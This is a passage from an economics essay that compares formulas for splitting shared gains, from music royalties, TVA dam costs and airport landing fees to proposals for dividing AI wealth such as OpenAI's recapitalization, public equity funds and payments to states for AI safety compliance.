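3. It divided these totals between recordings and songs, using ratios from Marx and from Joshua Gans, another of the owners' experts.

This gave a range of 11.8% to 18.3% of revenue for the songs. The Board chose 15.1%, up from a usual rate of 10.5%.

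The streaming services argued that it was arbitrary to combine figures from different models, but the court found this a reasonable way to weigh evidence. It struck down the rates because the Board had given no notice that it was considering tying songwriters' royalties to those of the record companies with no upper limit, and had not explained why it would not use the parties' previous settlement as a benchmark. REDEF's *Songwriters’ Streaming Royalties Have Been Determined (Finally)* reports that, after new proceedings, the Board retained the rise to 15.1% by 2022 but restored a ceiling. The final rule is the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023).

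According to the Cato Institute's article, no party seriously challenged the Shapley value, and nearly all had hired an economist who praised or at least tolerated it. They argued over the inputs, especially how many players to include. Marx treated all the streaming services as one player to offset the record companies' market power. Merging players can raise their combined share, as with the two holders of identical data. Gans submitted a similar example to the Board, in which one person owns a left glove, two others each own a right glove, and a pair is worth $1. The Shapley value gives the owner of the left glove about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each.

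The Cato Institute article objects that no real market would pay both owners of right gloves, since the one who made no sale would get nothing. Gans had anticipated this objection, arguing that a buyer might leave a second supplier some profit to keep it available as a competitor. The article says this story could justify almost any number. Gans (2018), in *Getting Pricing Right on Digital Music Copyright*, gives the Shapley value a more modest role, as one way to estimate what copyright holders could earn from their next best route to consumers.

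The article's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a Shapley calculation divides the whole surplus among everyone, but the Board controlled only one of the payments. If record companies charge more than their Shapley value, paying songwriters theirs will leave the streaming services with less than their own. The Board expected record companies to lower their prices to keep the services in business. One of its three judges dissented, partly because the record companies might keep their prices high or start their own services. The same problem would arise if a regulator set the share of AI revenue due to the owners of training data but did not limit what chip makers charged.

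For these proceedings, the law required the Board to consider a fair return for copyright owners and each side's contribution. For later ones, Congress replaced those aims with a standard based on the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have negotiated. A Shapley calculation submitted under the new standard therefore has to predict that rate, and the glove example suggests that it may do so poorly. Some rates need no new calculation. In July 2026, for example, the Copyright Royalty Board (2026) published a proposed partial settlement that would continue existing terms from 2028 to 2032.

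### Dams and runways

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an American public agency, faced a similar problem in the 1930s. It built dams that served navigation, flood control and electric power, and its 1933 founding act required it to allocate the costs among these purposes. The TVA investigated many methods and issued seven reports on its allocations, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*. The President approved the allocations, and the Federal Power Commission reviewed them in 1949.

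TVA said it relied on judgement, not on any one formula. J. S. Ransmeier, who studied the allocations in 1942, compared pure judgement to a "trance method" and concluded that TVA had used a formula and then rounded the results. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, traces how engineers refined this formula into the *separable costs–remaining benefits* method. It became the standard textbook method for dams with several purposes, and planners in Japan adopted it too.

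TVA's cost data can illustrate the method. The whole system cost $412.6 million. Without navigation it would have cost $367.4 million, so navigation's *separable cost* is the difference, $45.2 million. A separate navigation project would have cost $163.5 million, so sharing the system could save at most $118.3 million on navigation, its *remaining benefit*. The method charges each purpose its separable cost and divides the other $222.6 million in proportion to the remaining benefits. Navigation's share of that is $72.3 million, which brings its total to $117.5 million.

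The next table compares the result with two bargaining rules. Figures are in millions of dollars, and the last three columns do not show what TVA actually charged.

| Purpose | Cost of a separate project | Engineers' method | Shapley value | Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 | 117.5 | 117.8 | 116.2 |
| Flood control | 140.8 | 99.2 | 100.8 | 93.5 |
| Power | 250.1 | 196.0 | 194.0 | 202.8 |

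The engineers' method and the Shapley value differ by at most $2 million. Under the engineers' method, each purpose's saving is 39% of its remaining benefit. This is close to the idea behind the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and engineering textbooks taught the method before Kalai and Smorodinsky published their solution in 1975.

The method has the defect of not being monotonic, which means that a rise in total costs can reduce the charge for one purpose. Young shows that, in a version of the TVA data with higher total costs, a further overrun of $3 million would cut the charge for power by $169,000. Engineers kept using the method anyway, perhaps partly because navigation, flood control and power were purposes of a single agency, not parties that could withdraw.

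The other well-known precedent is Birmingham airport in England. Large aircraft need a longer and more expensive runway than small ones. The Shapley value divides the cost of a runway for the smallest aircraft equally among all landings. The extra cost of a runway for the next size is then divided among landings by all but the smallest aircraft, and so on. Young reports that the resulting charges for 1968–69 run from £4.86 per landing for the smallest type, a Fokker Friendship, to £162.24 for a Boeing 707. Boeing 707s made only 22 landings, over which the cost of the last extension was divided.

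Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, calculated these charges about eight years after the landings, so the charges cannot have been the basis for what airlines paid that year. The rule itself began outside game theory. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found that a simple rule that had already been proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value.

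Most disputes lack such a convenient structure. Young also considers 18 municipalities in southern Sweden that could share a water system. A full analysis would need the cost of a separate system for each of the 262,143 possible groups, so the researchers combined the municipalities into six units and estimated costs for those.

### Formulas among states

Governments have negotiated several sharing formulas without deriving them from axioms. The oldest is in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A country that extracts minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore pays nothing for the first five years. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value or volume of production. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year until the twelfth year, and stays at 7% after that.

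Dividing the income from mining the international seabed has been harder. The convention requires the International Seabed Authority to share this income equitably, with particular regard to developing countries, but does not define an equitable share. The Authority's finance committee has studied formulas based on population and income per person. Using such a formula means deciding how much more a poor country should get. Suppose two countries have equal populations and one has a quarter of the other's income per person. The poorer country gets four times as much if shares are inversely proportional to income per person, and twice as much if they are inversely proportional to its square root. Choosing between these two formulas requires an interpersonal comparison.

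The Authority ended its July 2025 session without adopting a sharing formula or the regulations needed for commercial mining. By then the United States, which never joined the convention, had ordered faster permits for seabed mining under its own law. This gives it a fallback that doesn't require sharing the proceeds with other states.

Tax negotiators made more progress with a formula, but then lost the support of the country that mattered most. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on *Amount A*, an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) plan for taxing companies with more than €20 billion in revenue. Countries where a company's customers live would gain the right to tax 25% of its profit above 10% of revenue. For example, a company with €40 billion in revenue and €8 billion in profit would have €4 billion above the threshold, and these countries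 could tax €1 billion of it. A country with 3% of the company's sales could tax €30 million.

The OECD published a draft treaty for Amount A in 2023, but in practice it cannot enter into force without American ratification, and many of the companies it would cover are American. In January 2025 the Trump administration declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. Amount A therefore has no legal effect. Some countries instead tax large digital companies' local revenue, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response.

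The pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025 is closer to a trade. Countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The WHO would distribute them according to risk and need. Poorer countries can withhold samples, as Indonesia did with bird flu in 2007 because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. The agreement left the details to an annex, which members had to adopt before countries could sign.

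### Why simple formulas get further

All these formulas use quantities that an outsider can check, such as sales, production, doses or the cost of a separate dam, and none uses utilities. To apply Nash's solution, L and P would have to agree on a measure of P's aversion to risk, which nobody can audit the way a tax official audits a profit margin.

The formulas also treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone unless negotiators add an adjustment for income. They usually leave out the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal, though the engineers' method includes it by counting the cost of a separate project. Even when a formula leaves it out, the disagreement point affects which percentage the parties will accept and whether they sign.

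Precedent helps formulas survive. The 25% rule lasted for years because nobody challenged it directly. The D.C. Circuit required the Copyright Royalty Board to explain why it would not start from an old settlement. The WHO's figures resemble options in its 2011 arrangement for influenza vaccines.

A court needs more than a familiar number to justify imposing it on an unwilling party. The Federal Circuit rejected 25% in patent cases because nothing tied it to the dispute. Governments could write 25% into Amount A without deriving it from anything because each remained free to refuse. Young suggests testing a principle of fairness by whether it can persuade parties with different interests to accept it voluntarily. By that test, Amount A succeeded with most governments, but not with the one that had the most to lose.

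## How AI gains are being divided so far

Companies, workers and governments have started to divide the wealth from AI. Like the negotiators of Amount A, they mostly use simple percentages, none of which appears to come from a bargaining solution. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes several proposals without naming a formal rule for setting the public's share. Bargaining theory can still help explain the deals, because each has parties, a no-deal outcome and a split.

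### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. Microsoft later invested more than $13 billion, and The Decoder reports that it claimed roughly 49% of the profits. OpenAI then wanted to turn the business into a company with ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. For this, it needed the consent of Microsoft and of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank also depended on the change, so a long delay would have been expensive.

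The parties completed the deal in October 2025. The table shows the stakes given in *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization*.

| Owner | Stake in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company keeps growing |
| Microsoft | About 27%, then worth about $135 billion |
| Other investors and employees | 47% |

Microsoft also kept its rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its position as exclusive cloud provider and its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

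Microsoft exchanged a capped claim on 49% of OpenAI's profits for 27% of its shares, which have no cap, and OpenAI could now raise money more easily. The lower percentage therefore isn't necessarily a concession. Without knowing what the old claim was worth, we can't calculate how much Microsoft gained or tell whether the split resembles any bargaining solution.

The attorneys general had a strong position because OpenAI could not go ahead over their objections. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After a review of more than a year, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would keep control and could appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a product's release.

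The deal therefore divided money and control separately. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the shares but chooses the company's whole board. That control may be weaker in practice. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The two boards can also overlap heavily, since Delaware required only that at least two of the nonprofit's directors be off the company's board within a year.

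OpenAI justifies the structure by its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The mission is a reason for the Foundation to control the company and hold a large stake in it, but it doesn't explain why the stake should be 26%. Any shares that OpenAI has sold since October 2025 will have reduced the original owners' percentages.

### Authors and chip workers

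Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers shows how the threat of a trial can determine how gains from AI are split. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training AI on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. At trial, a jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 for each pirated book. The case covered about 480,000 books, so Anthropic might have owed between $360 million and $72 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

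The settlement pays the same amount for a bestseller as for a forgotten novel, regardless of how much either book improved Anthropic's models. For most trade books, the author and the publisher each get half by default. Both rules resemble the equal splits of money that people often prefer in lab experiments. The settlement pays for past copying and gives writers no share of later AI profits.

In September 2025, after its union had threatened to strike, the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix agreed to put 10% of its annual operating profit into worker bonuses and removed the cap on each worker's bonus. The disagreement point was a strike, which costs a chip maker more when demand is high, so the AI boom strengthened the union's position. Because the percentage is fixed, workers gain as profits grow without bargaining again. But the deal doesn't help people at other companies who lose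 work to AI.

### Proposals for a public stake

The largest proposals would give the American public part ownership of AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an "American Equity Fund" in a 2021 essay. Companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and each adult would receive cash and stock (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*). After ten years, the original owners would have transferred about 22% of such a company to the public.

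In an April 2026 policy document, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, reports suggested that OpenAI might donate some of its own equity to start the fund.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more demanding bill that June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) gives the threshold as $200 million in annual sales. Sanders's office estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American just over $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the votes from the fund's stock to block decisions it thought would hurt the public.

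Altman asked to meet Sanders soon after Sanders announced the plan. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman supported public equity but not a 50% stake. Sanders wanted 50% to give the public decision-making power, and the two did not reach an agreement.

President Trump has also praised the idea of a public stake. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces'* describes a plan in which companies would give up shares voluntarily and the government might pay dividends to the public. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials also discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", which are savings accounts for children.

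| Proposal | Share of each company | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's essay, 2021 | 2.5% every year | Yes |
| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | 50%, once | Yes |
| Range favoured by industry advocates, June 2026 | 1–5% | No |
| OpenAI's reported idea, July 2026 | 5% | No |

The industry range comes from Axios (2026). The last row comes from a Financial Times report, which Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* summarises. Under the plan discussed, other leading American AI companies would each give 5% too, and the shares would go into a fund similar to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which uses the returns on invested oil revenue to make yearly payments to Alaskans.

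It is unclear how serious the 5% idea was. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A week later, Altman told Fortune (2026) that the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) had reported in June that Anthropic was staying out, although both it and OpenAI have published policy papers in favour of sharing AI's gains broadly.

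The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July 2026. In October, Trump told TIME only "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Cameron 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). Cameron also cites a report that Altman had privately denied the 5% plan.

Voters seem to support a much larger transfer than the companies do. In a June 2026 survey by the research firm Verasight, nearly 70% of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support was still 64% when the question included Sanders's backing of the plan. Verasight asked about half of the stock, so its results don't show how many people would accept 5% as fair.

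### Arguments over public ownership

Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth from AI because companies built it on humanity's shared knowledge and the work of tens of millions of writers, artists and other creators. This resembles the equal-claim baseline, which treats AI as partly a common resource. But if all of humanity supplied the knowledge, it is hard to see why only Americans, about 4% of the world's population, should receive the dividends.

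Shares have a practical advantage over a fixed payment because nobody has to predict how large AI's gains will be. If the companies become ten times as valuable, the public's stake does too. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the loss if their value fell. The public's fund would still lose value, though the public would not have paid for the shares.

Cameron objects that the government can't use its shares both to regulate companies and to pay the public. Technology companies usually pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits. A fund that distributed 5% a year would have to make them pay more, which would slow their growth, or sell shares and lose its votes. This is a serious problem for the promised $1,000 payments. But the fund could keep some influence for a long time. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, its stake would still be about 30% after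 ten years.

Cameron also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, because investors would pay less for companies after the government had taken half of them and said it wanted the power to slow them down. The Congressional Research Service says the companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional.

A smaller stake would give the government a conflict of interest when deciding whether to restrict a dangerous model. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that this would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want a fund as insurance against regulation and foreign competition. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington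 Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises government contracts as another possible motive.

If these critics are right, the public would give up something for its shares, so 5% would overstate its gain. A fund without voting rights would reduce the government's influence inside the companies but would not remove its financial incentive to regulate them lightly.

Zuckerman also reports that economists warn the United States would have to borrow to finance a wealth fund because it runs a deficit. Norway's fund, by contrast, invests oil revenue and now holds more than $390,000 per citizen. The warning is a good argument against buying AI shares with borrowed money, but it is much weaker if companies donate the shares or pay a tax in stock.

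### When would 5% be a Nash outcome?

We can calculate what disagreement point would make OpenAI's reported 5% idea Nash's solution. Suppose the company is worth 100 units if there is a deal, and its owners and the public both value money linearly. Nash's solution then gives the public 5 units if the owners' no-deal payoff is 90 units higher than the public's.

Without a deal, the public might get nothing, and disputes with the government might cost the owners a tenth of the company's value. In that case, the owners would keep 90 of 100 units without a deal and 95 with one, so each side would gain 5. At the $852 billion valuation that Outlook Business reports, the deal would avoid a loss of about $85 billion, and the public would get half of that, about $43 billion.

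Such disputes are plausible. According to Tom's Hardware, the 5% report came only days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Nvidia and AMD had also already agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chips sold in China in exchange for export licences.

The other possibility is that OpenAI fears a law like Sanders's:

1. Suppose the bill has a 10% chance of passing if there is no deal, and passing it would reduce the company's value from 100 units to 80. The owners and the public would then have 40 each.
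2. Without a deal, the owners can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 units. The public can expect 0.1 × 40 = 4.
3. A deal that rules out the bill saves the remaining 2 units. Nash's solution splits them equally, so the owners get 95 and the public gets 5.

In this example, the public gets 5 units no matter how much value the law would destroy. Its share is always half the probability that the law passes, because the law would take half the company. The 1–5% share that industry advocates favour would correspond to a 2–10% probability that the law passes.

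This calculation does not show that anyone reasoned this way, and almost any split can be Nash's solution if the disagreement point is chosen to fit. The deal would also have to stop Congress from passing the law later, which a president cannot promise. A company might hand over 5% of its shares and still face a 50% tax after the next election.

The 50% share in Sanders's bill would be Nash's solution if the two sides had equal fallbacks, for example if the government could close the company and leave both with nothing. But Congress could pass the bill without the companies' consent, so it is better understood as a way to change what the companies would get without a voluntary deal. Even if the bill never passes, a credible chance of passing could raise the share that companies are willing to offer.

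### Britain's proposed dividend

In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that relies more on exchange. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) suggests that the public take a share when its money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company create value. The fund would expand Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million venture fund that the government launched in 2026. The government has not yet backed the proposal.

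Electricity gives the British government something to bargain with. Byrne reports that 315 data-centre projects have applied for grid connections, some of them probably speculative, and that Microsoft has received connection dates as late as 2033. Suppose a data centre would be worth £1 billion to its owner with a connection now, but £600 million with one in 2033. If the earlier connection cost the public nothing and both sides valued money linearly, Nash's solution would give the public half of the £400 million gain, or £200 million.

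Connecting one project sooner may mean that a factory or housing estate waits longer. The government should account for that delay when it calculates the gain. It could also lose the project by asking for too much, since the company's real fallback may be to build a data centre abroad.

Byrne's main argument is that workers will adopt AI faster if they trust that they will share in the gains. If so, sharing could increase the total gains, and companies might accept a smaller percentage of them. He cites a May 2026 King's College London poll in which only 7% of the public expected the benefits of AI to be shared fairly, while 65% thought they would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. But the poll measures people's expectations, and does not show that a dividend would change how they use AI at work.

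### Shares for other countries

A national fund does little for people abroad. In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an open global investment model, which would let them buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would still set safety rules, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

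Bostrom defends the model partly on strategic grounds. A rival state that owned part of the leading project would have less reason to race against it, and influential investors in many countries would want to protect everyone's property rights. The model also needs fewer new institutions than an international project, because large companies already sell shares across borders.

Bostrom also argues that it could distribute the gains more equally than an American government project. One measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership. It would be about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

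That comparison is fair if the United States would otherwise keep all the gains, but a national project could also send money or technology abroad. The distribution is very unequal by either figure. People too poor to invest would depend on governments or charities to buy shares for them. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but replies that poor people might have even less influence under the realistic alternatives.

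Open investment involves no negotiated split, because each investor gets what it pays for. If the market price already reflects AI's expected profits, a poor country that buys shares gains only when the companies do better than expected. The shares could still be valuable insurance for a country that expects AI to destroy some of its exports. But this model requires investors to buy a claim to future gains, so it doesn't address the argument that some people already have one.

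Investors would also have to trust the host government's promise. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres in other countries, so that those countries could seize them if the host government took the foreign investors' shares. This gives the host more reason to keep its promise, but may also increase security risks.

### Benefits in return for safety

Other proposals would use AI's gains to persuade states to join safety agreements. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes that the United States offer other states benefits, such as money or monitored access to advanced models, if they regulate AI at home and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. The post compares this to the Marshall Plan, under which American aid helped rebuild Western Europe and strengthened American alliances.

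Suppose that complying with an agreement would cost P 10 units and be worth 30 units to L. Both would gain if L paid P between 10 and 30 units. If they valued money linearly and the agreement had no other effects, Nash's solution would be a payment of 20.

Needing other states to comply with AI safety measures gives states a practical reason to share the gains from AI, even if they reject every moral argument for doing so. But the payment depends on how much a state's compliance is worth, so a country that could build a dangerous system would get more than a poor country that could not. A state might start a risky AI programme just to be paid to stop it. Paying for general safety measures, such as inspections or secure data centres, would reduce this incentive.

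Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". The announced topics include beneficial use, human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Including beneficial use gives poorer countries an opening to ask for access or money, but the announcement leaves any division of the gains to later negotiations.

Material benefits may not be enough to compensate a state for giving up its own advanced AI programme. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States might then have to share power, for instance by giving the other state a say in how the most advanced systems develop. Otherwise, China might fear that the United States would break the agreement and keep control of a decisive technology.

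The form of the benefit affects whether each side can trust the other. If L provides access to a model over the internet, it can cut P off for breaking the rules, but also for any other reason. The post suggests that the parties move in small, reversible steps, or hand valuable resources to a third party that would release them only if both complied. For example, China could at first pause a programme without dismantling it.

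These safeguards may stop working once one state has a very large lead. The post warns that advanced AI could let the leader break almost any commitment with few consequences, and that other states may foresee this and refuse otherwise attractive deals. Payment in advance would be more credible but, as with F and G, it could also help the recipient restart the race.
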